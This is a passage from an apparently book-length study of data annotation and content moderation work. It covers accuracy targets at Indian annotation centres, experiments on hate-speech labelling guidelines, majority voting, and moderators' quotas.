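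## Targets and accuracy scores at two annotation centres in India

A fixed list of labels limits the answers an annotator can give. Many annotators also work to an hourly target and an accuracy score, which affect how long they can think and what happens to them when they disagree. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied these targets and scores at two outsourcing centres in smaller Indian cities and towns. Between June and August 2022, Srravya Chandhiramowuli made four visits of a week each and spent 160 hours observing eight teams. She sat beside annotators as they worked and talked to 30 annotators, eight team leaders and seven managers at their desks, over lunch and on the bus. She also held nine long interviews, all with senior team leaders or managers.

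Both centres got their projects from a Bangalore company that the researchers call Data Futures. The annotators were typically recent graduates in their twenties, and more than half the staff were women. Some drew outlines around buildings for a map, and others decided whether two online listings were for the same product. At one centre, Chandra DF, nearly 100 people supported shops without tills, where cameras and weight sensors track what shoppers pick up and software bills them after they leave. When the software couldn't calculate a bill, an annotator watched the video and corrected it.

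### What the centres counted

For the shops, the client told Chandra DF each week how many people it wanted on each shift. The night shift was usually the largest because it coincided with busy hours in North America. The client also wanted extra staff when there was a match at a stadium with one of these shops. Managers scheduled everyone's six monthly days off around these numbers, and team leaders took attendance at the start of each shift.

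Almost every project had an hourly tracker, often a shared spreadsheet in which annotators entered the number of tasks they had finished. One team leader announced a minimum of 25 an hour and told annotators that they could go to lunch only when they had reached it. The product project had a daily target of 250. Das, a junior team leader there, looked for people who had matched only 30 or 40 products in the morning, because they would probably rush in the afternoon and make mistakes. According to *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), annotation platforms with progress dashboards and quality modules have now largely replaced such spreadsheets.

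An hourly target made little sense for the shops because an annotator might receive six tasks in one hour and 20 in the next. The centre instead calculated each annotator's average handling time, the mean number of minutes spent on a task of a given type. A daily report showed this average in green if it was within the baseline agreed with the client and in red if it was over.

Senior annotators checked finished work. If they changed an answer, the centre recorded an error against the annotator who gave it, and these errors determined their accuracy rate. Annotators often discussed doubtful items with their neighbours before submitting them, but Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe no procedure for appealing against a correction.

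The centres gave annotators a performance score from 1 to 4, with separate parts for productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". Managers graded goodwill by how compliant annotators were, whether they helped their teammates and how often they took unplanned leave. Annotators with a low hourly count might have to postpone lunch and explain themselves to the team leader. Low accuracy could lead to a lecture, closer scrutiny and a worse rating. The study reports no dismissals, so these penalties seem milder than the bans in the Latin American platforms' instructions.

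They also seem milder than those at some Chinese centres. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 AI trainers for *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training*, and one of the researchers worked as an intern at an annotation centre for nine weeks. Clients typically demanded more than 95% accuracy, and the penalties included pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining. Zimo, who had been both an annotator and a reviewer, defined accuracy as "meeting clients' requirements".

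### How clients and managers set the targets

Before starting a new type of task, the Indian centres ran a trial they called benchmarking. Some annotators worked on the new data for an hour or so, and the centre proposed their average output as the target. Work could begin only when the client agreed, and clients often wanted more. Raghu, a senior team leader at Veera DF, one of the two centres, recalled that his team had found 50 tasks an hour realistic for a mapping project, but the client had tried some samples itself and expected 60 to 70.

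The annotators knew the new data best, but their managers had reason not to argue too hard with clients because they were also asking them for more work. Veera DF started with a team of five for one large corporation in 2012, and ten years later it employed more than 1,500 people on that client's projects.

Some of the counting came from the centres themselves. Clients received only totals in their daily reports, and the centres kept the hourly breakdown for their own use. Chandra DF also checked the shop tasks at its own expense. Balaji, a manager there, said that the client wasn't very focused on quality at the time. The centre showed the client an accuracy figure of 99.5% and proposed that the client pay for dedicated checkers.

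A benchmark also measures people while they are fresh. Kantha, a senior manager at headquarters, said that clients did not acknowledge how hard it was to repeat the first hour's output all day. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of image annotation, lends this some support. It includes the time a worker has gone without a rest among its explanations for answers that differ from the majority's, along with differences in skill and blurred or half-hidden objects.

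### "Regime of counting" and "total countability"

Chandhiramowuli and her co-authors call this arrangement a regime of counting, a phrase they take from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who wrote about the use of numbers in American politics. In such a regime, people organise an activity through counts, and whoever controls the counts controls much of the activity. Counting becomes so ordinary that few people ask who chose the numbers or what they omit. The regime rests on a belief in "total countability", the idea that numbers can capture everything important about the work. For example, managers could see that helping a colleague mattered, so they used the goodwill score to make it part of a grade.

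This system did not suit some of the best work. In one set of videos, three children ran between the aisles putting items in a cart while the adult with them took many of the items out. Three or four annotators divided up the videos, each followed one child, and together they worked out what the family had left with. The centre's records linked each answer to a single annotator, so they could not show that several people had produced this one.

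The researchers use such scenes to argue that counting discourages annotators from using their judgement. Clients have the final say on the targets. To measure people against a target, a centre has to divide the work into separate tasks, each with one annotator and one correct answer. Annotators then have good reason to avoid unclear items, because thinking about them lowers the hourly count and a wrong guess lowers accuracy. The client therefore loses human judgement on the items that need it most. The researchers conclude that counting "creates the conditions for humans to behave more like machines".

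The evidence for the clients' power is fairly strong because managers at both centres described it in detail, although the researchers did not interview the clients. The trackers also clearly show that work was separated into individual right or wrong answers.

The evidence that annotators avoid unclear items is thinner and rests mainly on an episode at Veera DF. An annotator called Teju could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game. She read the description closely and asked her colleagues, who took turns comparing the two listings, but none of them was sure. Ram, another annotator, then told her to skip it: "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!" His remark shows how accuracy scores can discourage annotators from answering, but the study gives no figures for how often people skipped tasks for this reason.

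The researchers also did not examine the finished datasets, so the loss to the client is an inference. If the listing did not contain enough information, skipping it was better than guessing. It would have helped the client to know that several people had read the listing and could not find the answer in it, but the study mentions no way for Teju to record that.

The comparison with machines is an interpretation, and some of the observations count against it. Teju's group read the listing, discussed it and weighed the consequences of a mistake. The annotators who followed the children devised a sensible division of labour without being told to. These annotators adapted to the score without giving up their own judgement, and the researchers' wording, "creates the conditions", allows for that. To show a shift in judgement, the researchers would have needed to find that annotators no longer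 saw such items as unclear. Zhang and colleagues go further, reporting that Chinese workers had to "adapt their thought processes", but their short paper does not compare what workers thought before and after.

### A test that rewards prediction

This invented example shows how a score can hide what workers think. A requester sets 100 test questions, and a worker must match the requester's answers on at least 95 to keep her job. She considers every question carefully and disagrees with the requester on 10. If she gives her own answers, she scores 90 and loses the job. If she correctly predicts the requester's answers and gives those instead, she scores 100.

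Call her Anna, and suppose that she chooses to predict. Three other workers, Bela, Carl and Dina, take the same test:

| Worker | Private view | Way of answering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Disagrees on 10 | Predicts the requester's answers | 100 |
| Bela | Agrees on all 100 | Says what she thinks | 100 |
| Carl | Disagrees on 10 | Says what he thinks | 90 |
| Dina | Agrees on all 100 | Makes 10 careless slips | 90 |

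The accuracy scores don't show that Anna only complied while Bela agreed, or that Carl had considered objections while Dina was careless. The requester keeps Anna and Bela and dismisses Carl and Dina.

Anna doesn't know which items are test questions, so she has to predict the requester's answer on every item. Suppose she would also disagree with the requester on a tenth of the ordinary items. In a batch of 10,000, she then gives what she thinks is the requester's opinion instead of her own on about 1,000 items, so the requester doesn't get the second opinion it paid for on those items.

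This matters when the requester can be wrong, but not when the answer is a convention. A requester who has decided that a shirt in a mirror counts as clothing wants workers to apply that decision even if they disagree. But if a requester's answer key wrongly calls a video game a film, Anna will repeat the mistake, and her perfect score will make the key look more accurate than it is.

Repeating the test after a few weeks would at least separate Carl from Dina. Carl would object to the same 10 items again. If Dina slips at random on a tenth of the questions each time, she should get only about one question in 100 wrong both times (0.1 × 0.1). Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, recommend repeat measurements, but cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology included them. A repeat would not expose Anna, because she is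 perfectly consistent. To learn her own view, the requester would have to ask for it separately and promise not to score it.

The Indian centres differ from this example in two ways. In the study, checkers corrected annotators' finished work instead of scoring them on test questions, and annotators with poor scores risked a lecture and a worse rating, but not necessarily their jobs. These differences weaken the pressure to predict, but annotators still do best by anticipating the checker's corrections.

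### Careless work, fraud and arbitrary managers

A requester could fairly reply that without scores it would pay for many worthless labels. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label Reddit posts. Agreement in the first two batches of 1,000 was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected level of about 0.80. The researchers checked the labels and found that several prolific workers had not read the posts, although they had passed the usual entry requirements, including an approval rate of at least 98%. The researchers then identified such workers with a score that is low for near-random labelling, removed their labels and had the posts labelled again. Agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. Excluding people who disagree with everybody else usually raises agreement, so the rise alone proves little, but the researchers had already found careless work by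 checking the labels.

*SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shopping, gives a similar example. One worker chose the same option for 5,540 of 7,644 answers. The researchers screened out workers who favoured one option this heavily regardless of the item. It is hard to see this pattern of answers as a principled objection to the labels.

Numbers can also protect annotators. Raghu could cite his figure of 50 tasks an hour to push back against the client's wishes. When the annotation tool failed for three hours, a note in the daily report explained the low total. It is harder for a manager to favour someone when judging by a published target than by a general impression of who works hard. The goodwill score gives little such protection because it is a manager's impression expressed as a number.

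How much a score protects workers depends on whether they can challenge it. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on British call centres, where software rates conversations. Staff felt less negative about these tools if they could contest a score and managers could correct the software's mistakes. Call-centre work is not annotation, but the grievance about scoring is similar.

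Some recent annotation projects let annotators challenge reviewers' decisions. In the video captioning project described in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators earn a bonus for accurate work and lose it if a reviewer corrects their errors. Reviewers earn $15 for a set in which the annotator was at least 90% accurate on every task, and up to $35 when accuracy was very low, so they have a reason to find mistakes. To discourage false corrections, the project penalises reviewers whose corrections are wrong, audits their work at random and lets annotators request a regrade. Carl could request a regrade under this system, although the people deciding it would still work for the project.

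Requesters can also keep a record of disagreement. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 annotators labelled the sentiment of comments about the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, and about 2% of the items were test questions. The project paused annotators whose agreement fell too low, retrained them on the relevant ambiguous cases and let them qualify again. When two annotators disagreed, a senior colleague chose the final label, but the project kept both original answers and the annotators' confidence ratings. Retraining may still teach annotators to predict the expected answer, but later researchers can see where the annotators differed.

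Whether a penalty makes sense depends on why the labels differ. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and identified five causes of disagreement. An annotator may not have followed the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, the item may contain too little information, the answer may depend on personal values, or the requester may have chosen the wrong kind of annotator. Better discipline can help only with the first. Harvey and colleagues also cite *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the Chinese fieldwork, in which managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors, rejected them in bulk and did not pay for them.

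Accuracy scores are least informative where opinion is evenly divided. Suppose 55% of careful people prefer one of two chatbot answers. Two careful people will then agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while somebody who tosses a coin will agree with either of them 50% of the time. An expert who checks an annotator's choices against her own can therefore hardly tell a careful annotator from one who chooses at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) found in real data that expert checks misjudged annotators more often when preferences were close to evenly split.

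### Monitoring how annotators work

Some platforms also monitor how annotators behave while working. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes working for an unnamed AI training platform that required workers to use its tracking software. The software treated mouse movement as a sign of work, and anyone whose productivity score fell below 65% risked restricted access to tasks. Salomons learned to move the mouse while reading and stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching videos. This is one person's account, but Salomons, like Teju, had reason to avoid the tasks that needed the most attention.

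In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about such tracking in four EU countries against Scale AI, whose platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, including ones that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be used to reconstruct a work session as a video. Scale AI rejects the allegations. According to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026), the company says it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, and regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November.

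## Hate-speech labelling with strict and with open guidelines

Accuracy scores, test questions and bans all push annotators to give one expected answer. Whether that is a fault depends partly on the task. If one annotator calls a product a film and another calls it a video game, at least one is probably mistaken. But if they disagree about whether a joke about immigrants is hateful, both may have understood the joke and differ about what counts as hate. The website hosting the joke still has to decide whether to remove it, and its users can fairly expect those decisions to be consistent over time.

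Hate speech is therefore a good test of whether disciplining annotators' judgement is a flaw in annotation instructions or their purpose. It also suits experiments, because researchers can give several groups the same posts and change only the instructions.

### One rule or many opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of annotation guidelines in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators set their own opinions aside and all apply the requester's written rule. Under descriptive guidelines, they give their own opinions, and the requester treats the labels much like survey responses.

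Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach inherently better, but they object to datasets whose creators never chose between them. One team gave its annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, including the use of a "problematic" hashtag, but left them to judge which hashtags were problematic. Another team, led by Thomas Davidson, supplied a short definition that depended partly on what the annotator thought the writer intended. When annotators disagree under such instructions, nobody can tell whether they read the rule differently or hold different opinions.

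To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues took 200 tweets from Davidson's collection and recruited 60 annotators in the UK through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They randomly divided the annotators into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same tweets, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful, but each group received different instructions.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
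|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Definition | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Guideline | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The kappa is Fleiss' version, which works for more than two annotators. The opinion group's agreement was 73.9%, but the figures imply that one of the two labels made up about four-fifths of its answers, in which case chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67%. The definition group did no better, although it was asked about criteria and not feelings. Its members also tended to disagree with one another about the same tweets that divided the opinion group, which suggests that people with only a short definition fall back on their own views.

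The detailed guidelines made a very large difference, though perhaps not as large as the table suggests. The guideline group's prompt also included an instruction to disregard whether they personally found a post hateful, which is missing from the definition group's prompt as printed in the paper. The choice of tweets also matters. Davidson's annotators had split two to one on all 200, so the experiment left out the clear cases on which people would agree without guidelines.

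Even so, the study provides evidence that was missing from the argument over whether clients' instructions or annotators' prejudices shape a dataset more. For these tweets, personal differences affected the labels a lot when the instructions were short or open, but only a little when they were detailed. The paper describes no bans or lost pay for unexpected answers, so a clear rule can produce agreement without the threats that platform workers face.

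The result is evidence that annotators followed the guidelines, as the researchers had openly asked them to. It doesn't show that anyone in the guideline group came to see the tweets differently. A follow-up could have tested for this by asking that group for their personal opinions and comparing these with the opinion group's answers.

### Recording the reason for a label

Two annotators who choose the same label may have applied different rules, and ordinary annotation doesn't record which rules they used. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose a method that does record them. The requester splits the guidelines into separate rules. For each text x, annotators record the set of rules that apply, h(x), and never see the final labels. The requester then uses a key to convert each rule g into a label, r(g).

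One benefit is that projects with different definitions can reuse the same annotations. If an annotator reads the post "Women are evil" and picks a rule about demeaning descriptions of women, one project can label the post "sexist" and another can label it "hate speech" without anyone rereading it.

Ruggeri and colleagues tried the method on a different task, deciding whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. Two annotators labelled 200 sentences in the ordinary way, while two others chose from 12 rules. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. On the final labels, it was 0.54 and 0.62 in the two batches for the first pair, and 0.46 and 0.58 for the second. Agreement on the rules themselves was only 0.29 and 0.39. The second pair disagreed about which rules applied in 115 cases, but in 66 of those their choices still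 led to the same label, so a dataset that stored only labels would have counted those 66 as agreement.

Choosing rules provides extra information, but it took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with about 60 for ordinary labelling. The two annotators who did ordinary labelling said that they relied less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the study went on, except with hard sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that the two may have absorbed the rules during training, in which case their own criteria had become the requester's. They may equally have returned to their earlier habits. The labels of two people are not enough to tell which happened.

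The method also leaves annotators knowing less about the consequences of their choices, although the requester learns much more about their reasons. An annotator who thinks a harmless joke shouldn't be labelled hate speech can't object to a rule if she doesn't know that it leads to that label.

### Changes to the screen, the order and the examples

Requesters influence labels in ways they never write down as rules. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 Americans through the platform Prolific to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same kind of tutorial, with definitions and examples, and could look up the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs and collected three answers per tweet for each design.

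| Screen design | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

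The gap between 26.8% and 33.5% amounts to nearly 600 more hate-speech labels on the same tweets. The single screen produced the lowest rates for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

The order of the two questions has a smaller and less stable effect. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which 1,007 annotators labelled 20 tweets. According to Kern and colleagues, annotators called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The larger experiment found a difference in the same direction between the two comparable designs, but it was 1.4 percentage points instead of 7.3.

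Kern and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each design. They tested each model on labels from all five designs and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. Scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech, so the choice of screen had a modest effect on the models. Models did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from the others.

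Labels also seem to depend on the tweets that annotators have already read. An abstract in Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) reports a further analysis of the five designs. In all five, annotators were less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive the later it appeared in their batch. The researchers had put tweets into batches at random, so the later ones were no milder on average. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* likewise finds that judgements change with the order of items.

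Tired annotators may choose "neither" just to finish. Or they may have become used to abuse, so that a tweet that would have shocked them at the start now seems ordinary. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) contains a rare first-hand account of something similar. After scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, an annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. That would be a shift in judgement during the task that no requester had asked for. But this is one person's recollection of a different kind of labelling, so fatigue remains a good explanation for the tweet labels.

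Examples in the instructions can influence people more when they write text than when they choose a label. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 test sets for language models, which included many questions written by paid workers. In a set about the duration of events, all three sample questions contained "how long", and so did nearly 88% of the workers' questions. Across the 14 sets, the main pattern in the samples appeared in about 60% of the collected material.

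"How long" is also a natural way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues collected questions from ten graduate students, using instructions with and without samples. The pattern appeared in 68% of questions when the students saw samples and in 38% when they did not. On a second task, "What is the name" fell from 32% with samples to 8% without them. The trial was small, but it suggests that the samples were at least partly responsible. Requesters may blame workers for repetitive phrasing that their own instructions encouraged.

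Open instructions also influence labels, because the way a requester asks for people's own views affects the views it gets. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 participants who were encouraged to draw on lived experience with a control group of 44. The encouraged group gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 against 2.78. Its labels were also more varied, with an entropy of 2.05 bits per item against 1.88. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same label and rises as the answers spread out. Measured entropy also tends to rise with the number of raters, so the encouraged group's larger size may account for part of the entropy gap.

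### What a majority vote throws away

Suppose three of five annotators see no hate in a post and two do. If the requester keeps only the majority's label, the dataset stores "none", and a developer who downloads the labels can't distinguish this post from one in which all five saw no hate. A model that labels the post "hate" is scored as wrong, although two of the five annotators chose the same label.

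The stored label also depends on which five people happened to do the task. Suppose 40% of all available annotators would call the post hateful. The chance that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators see no hate is:

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ + 10 × 0.4² × 0.6³ ≈ 0.68

A different group of five annotators would therefore have produced the label "hate" nearly a third of the time. Hiring more annotators solves that problem, since with 101 of them "none" wins about 98% of the time. But it also makes it almost certain that the stored label won't reflect the view of the 40%.

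How much this matters depends on who was outvoted. If the two annotators were careless, the vote corrected their mistake. But if they belong to the group that the post insults, and the same thing happens on hundreds of similar posts, voting removes that group's view from the dataset. This is a realistic worry because *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026) cites research in which annotators were significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial identity.

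The requester has paid for all five answers and could keep them all. Developers can train a model on the proportions, so that this post counts as 40% hateful, or model each annotator separately. Röttger and colleagues describe a more elaborate method, jury learning, in which a model predicts how a group of annotators with particular social characteristics would judge a post. Even with these methods, five people are not a good sample of the public. Röttger and colleagues cite one project that collected opinions from 641 annotators, but on only 15 posts.

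Under prescriptive guidelines, a three-to-two split means that either an annotator misapplied the rule or the rule doesn't settle the case. A majority vote can correct occasional mistakes, but if the rule is unclear, the vote hides a problem that the requester should fix. Even a requester who wants a single answer therefore has good reason to look at the individual votes.

### The case for a uniform rule

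Some organisations need labels that follow a rule, whatever the annotators think of it, as when a social media company trains software to enforce its content policy. The same need arises in contract law. Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on 100 online terms of service in which annotators had marked unfair clauses and selected the reasons from a list that legal experts had drawn up. An annotator who personally doesn't mind a clause should still mark it if one of those reasons applies. Otherwise, the model would learn her personal preferences, and users would mistake them for a legal assessment.

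Röttger and colleagues also argue that a written guideline makes the requester more accountable, because other people can read the belief the requester wants to put into the data, challenge it and propose a better one. The unexplained opinions of 20 anonymous annotators are much harder to challenge. Researchers could criticise the hate-speech tasks given to Venezuelan workers, for example, because they could read the instructions and see that the definition protected only certain groups.

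This argument only works if people outside the project can see the guidelines, and often they can't. A whistleblower had to leak the 300 pages of rules that Facebook's moderators were using in 2021. Academic researchers have less reason for secrecy, but Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, found that they often don't publish their guidelines either. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers had released the guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and reported how they trained annotators for 18.7%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues think the true rates across the field may be lower, because their search favoured papers that emphasised annotation.

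Readers would need to see the annotation screens as well as the guidelines, since Kern and colleagues obtained different labels from different screens under identical definitions. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, so some of the annotators' own opinions will enter the data under any guidelines.

### Whose view becomes the rule

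Critics of forced consensus ask who wrote the rule. Smart and colleagues argue that a requester gets "epistemic authority", the standing to say what a category means, mainly because it pays for the work. That authority then passes to the model, whose outputs look like findings about the world. Smart and colleagues also borrow the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) from psychology. Psychologists long tested theories on people from such societies and generalised the results to everyone. In annotation, people in WEIRD countries typically write the instructions, while most annotators live elsewhere and often judge material from societies they don't know.

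A disputed label may therefore reflect a mix of the annotator's own culture, what she can recognise in the material, and her guess about what the requester wants.

An experiment on racial bias shows how hard it is to separate compliance from a shift in judgement. Annotators tend to rate tweets in African American English as more toxic than other tweets. Researchers led by Maarten Sap told some annotators when a tweet resembled that dialect. Smart and colleagues write that the bias then disappeared completely, whereas Röttger and colleagues describe the same research as reducing bias without definitively eliminating it. Smart and colleagues offer two explanations. The annotators may have adjusted their answers to avoid looking racist, which would be compliance, or the information may have helped them understand the tweets better, which would be a welcome shift in judgement.

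*The Consensus Trap* argues more broadly that machine-learning researchers treat annotators as noisy sensors whose answers can be averaged to find the true label. Munir and her co-authors reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that this habit erases minority views, presents Western norms as universal, and leads workers in insecure jobs to give the answers that requesters want. They use two Sanskrit terms for justice, *niti* (correct procedure, with the same rules for everybody) and *nyaya* (the removal of actual wrongs). In their view, current annotation pursues *niti* at the expense of *nyaya*.

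The review is better at explaining how consensus can do harm than at showing how often it does. About three-quarters of the papers come from three conferences on human-computer interaction, cooperative work and fairness. Only 55 come from ACL and NeurIPS, the two large technical conferences in the review. The search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which are mostly used by people already worried about these problems. Julian Posada co-wrote both the review and the study of the Latin American platforms, so the review's conclusions about compliant workers aren't wholly independent of that fieldwork. Some disagreement is also noise, such as the labels from workers who didn't read the Reddit posts they were labelling.

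### What agreement can measure

Much of this dispute is about what the labels are meant to measure. Harvey and colleagues apply the theory of measurement from the social sciences, in which a researcher defines a concept, designs an instrument to measure it, applies the instrument, and then examines the results for reliability and validity. Kappa measures reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) but not validity (whether they capture the concept).

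Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting one another, which made single sentences hard to label, so her team labelled longer passages to raise agreement among annotators. As a result, a remark that a woman had wanted sex could count once even if the jury heard it several times. The researcher knew that repetition might affect a jury. Using longer passages made the labels more reliable but a worse measure of how often the jury heard the stereotype.

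By the same reasoning, the guideline group's kappa of 0.78 is encouraging if the labels are meant to record which tweets break a particular written rule. If they are meant to record which tweets people find hateful, the guideline group's labels measure the wrong thing, because annotators were instructed to leave out their own reactions. The opinion group's kappa of 0.20 would then reflect public disagreement and would not be a reason to discard the labels.

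The argument for uniformity is therefore strongest when annotators apply a policy or law that somebody has the authority to adopt and that others can read and contest. The instructions are then meant to constrain the annotators' judgement, so the annotators don't oversee the rule. They are, however, well placed to notice where it fails, and a sensible requester would give them a way to report this.

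The critics are right about tasks whose purpose is to find out what people think. A company that wants to know whether users will accept its moderation needs to know where annotators disagree, and so does a legislature or platform that is still deciding what to prohibit. Labels produced under a strict guideline would only reflect these organisations' own assumptions. Annotators have more influence in these tasks, but like survey respondents, they don't decide what to do with the results.

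The critics also have a strong case against general-purpose datasets that label posts simply as "hateful" or "toxic". Developers may use such a dataset for purposes its creators didn't consider, and they can't tell from a single label whose standard it reflects. For annotators, the worst arrangement is a vague rule with strict scoring, as in Gonzalo's hate-speech tasks on Workerhub.

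## Content moderators who apply and bend platform rules

Content moderators judge posts on live platforms, and their decisions can take a post down. The annotators in the hate-speech experiments made the same kind of judgement about tweets, but their labels had no effect on the tweets themselves. Moderators also routinely review posts that software has picked out, and they can overrule the software. They therefore seem better candidates for overseers than annotators who circle tomatoes.

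### From a flagged post to a training example

Platforms publish general rules for users and give moderators a more specific internal version. *Commercial Content Moderation* (Roberts, 2016) quotes a moderator at a large Silicon Valley firm who said his employer kept its itemised rules secret because users who knew them would post right up to the limit.

A post reaches a moderator when users report it or software flags it. SHARE Foundation's *Forgotten humans-in-the-loop* describes two kinds of software. One compares new uploads with a database of material that platforms have already banned, such as a video of a mass shooting. The other uses machine learning to predict whether a new post breaks a rule. On some platforms the software can remove a post by itself. Moderators review the posts for which the model's prediction is uncertain, along with appeals from users who think it was wrong.

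A moderator looks at a post, finds the rule that applies and chooses an action, such as leaving the post up, removing it or "de-ranking" it (making it less visible). *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 moderators in India about how they make these decisions. The moderators typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, according to the University of Queensland's summary of the study, *Judgement call* (2025).

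An auditor then checks some of the moderator's decisions against the ones that the platform's policy calls for. Glasswings' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet* (2025), an article on the same study, puts the required accuracy at 95% or more. A moderator who handles 1,500 items a shift at 95% accuracy makes about 75 decisions that an auditor would call mistakes. As at the Indian annotation centres, a decision counts as accurate if it matches the expected one.

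Once a moderator has confirmed that a post violates the rules, engineers can use it to help train the next version of the software.

The moderator oversees the software at only one of these steps, when she decides a flagged or appealed case and can restore a post that the software removed. She decides one post at a time, much as the operators at Julie Desk approved emails, and has no say in how confident the software must be before it acts alone. She doesn't normally see its confident mistakes, because a post that it wrongly removes reaches her only if the user appeals, and one that it wrongly leaves up only if somebody reports it. At the audit, her own decisions are checked. Those decisions may influence the next model, but engineers choose the data and adjust the model.

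Time pressure weakens even a moderator's check on single posts. The moderators in India were more likely to rely on automated tools to remove flagged words and phrases, because this was quicker than assessing the posts independently. If such removals end up in the training data, the next model learns partly from the previous model's suggestions, which a moderator accepted.

### Working against the clock

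Sarah T. Roberts's book *Behind the Screen* (2019) was the first extensive ethnography of this work, based on eight years of fieldwork. Roberts began in 2012 with seven people at three firms and later interviewed others, including five workers in Manila. According to Akgul's *Book Review* (2019), the book covers social media companies' own offices, boutique firms, call centres, and websites that hand out small paid tasks. This sample can show how the work is organised in different workplaces, but not how common each arrangement is.

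Josh Santos, who moderated videos at the Silicon Valley firm that Roberts calls MegaTech, compared the job to factory work. The five workers in Manila checked profiles for a dating app, among other tasks. Their quota had risen from 100 tickets an hour to 150, while their team had shrunk from 105 to 24. The workers gave cheaper competition from India as one explanation. These quotas look very different from the one at FanBase, an American platform with its own moderation staff. Roberts, Wood and Eadon studied it under that pseudonym in 2020 in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*.

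| Workplace | Target | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Manila call centre | 150 tickets an hour | 24 seconds |
| Moderators in India | About 1,500 items in eight hours | 19 seconds |
| FanBase | 500 tickets a week | Nearly 5 minutes in a 40-hour week |

The comparison is inexact because a FanBase ticket could concern an entire chat room and FanBase staff had other duties. But the difference is large enough to affect what a moderator can do, since someone with five minutes can read the conversation around a message.

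Ruckenstein and Turunen (2020), in *Re-humanizing the Platform*, argue that platforms press moderators to work like machines. They contrast this with a "logic of care", in which moderation is the continuous upkeep of a platform's culture and deals with mess and disorder as well as illegal or improper messages. A moderator with a queue of flagged posts handles each one separately, while one who worked by the logic of care might notice an argument turning nasty and step in before anybody broke a rule.

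Chatterjee and colleagues offer some evidence on whether moderators come to think as the platform requires. They found that moderators relied on recognising patterns, their own perceptions, knowledge they shared with colleagues, and ways of working faster. Once experienced moderators had made sense of a kind of post, they used that understanding in later decisions. Their judgement may have shifted, or they may be using shortcuts at work without believing in them, and interviews alone can't establish which.

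### Discretion on a patients' website

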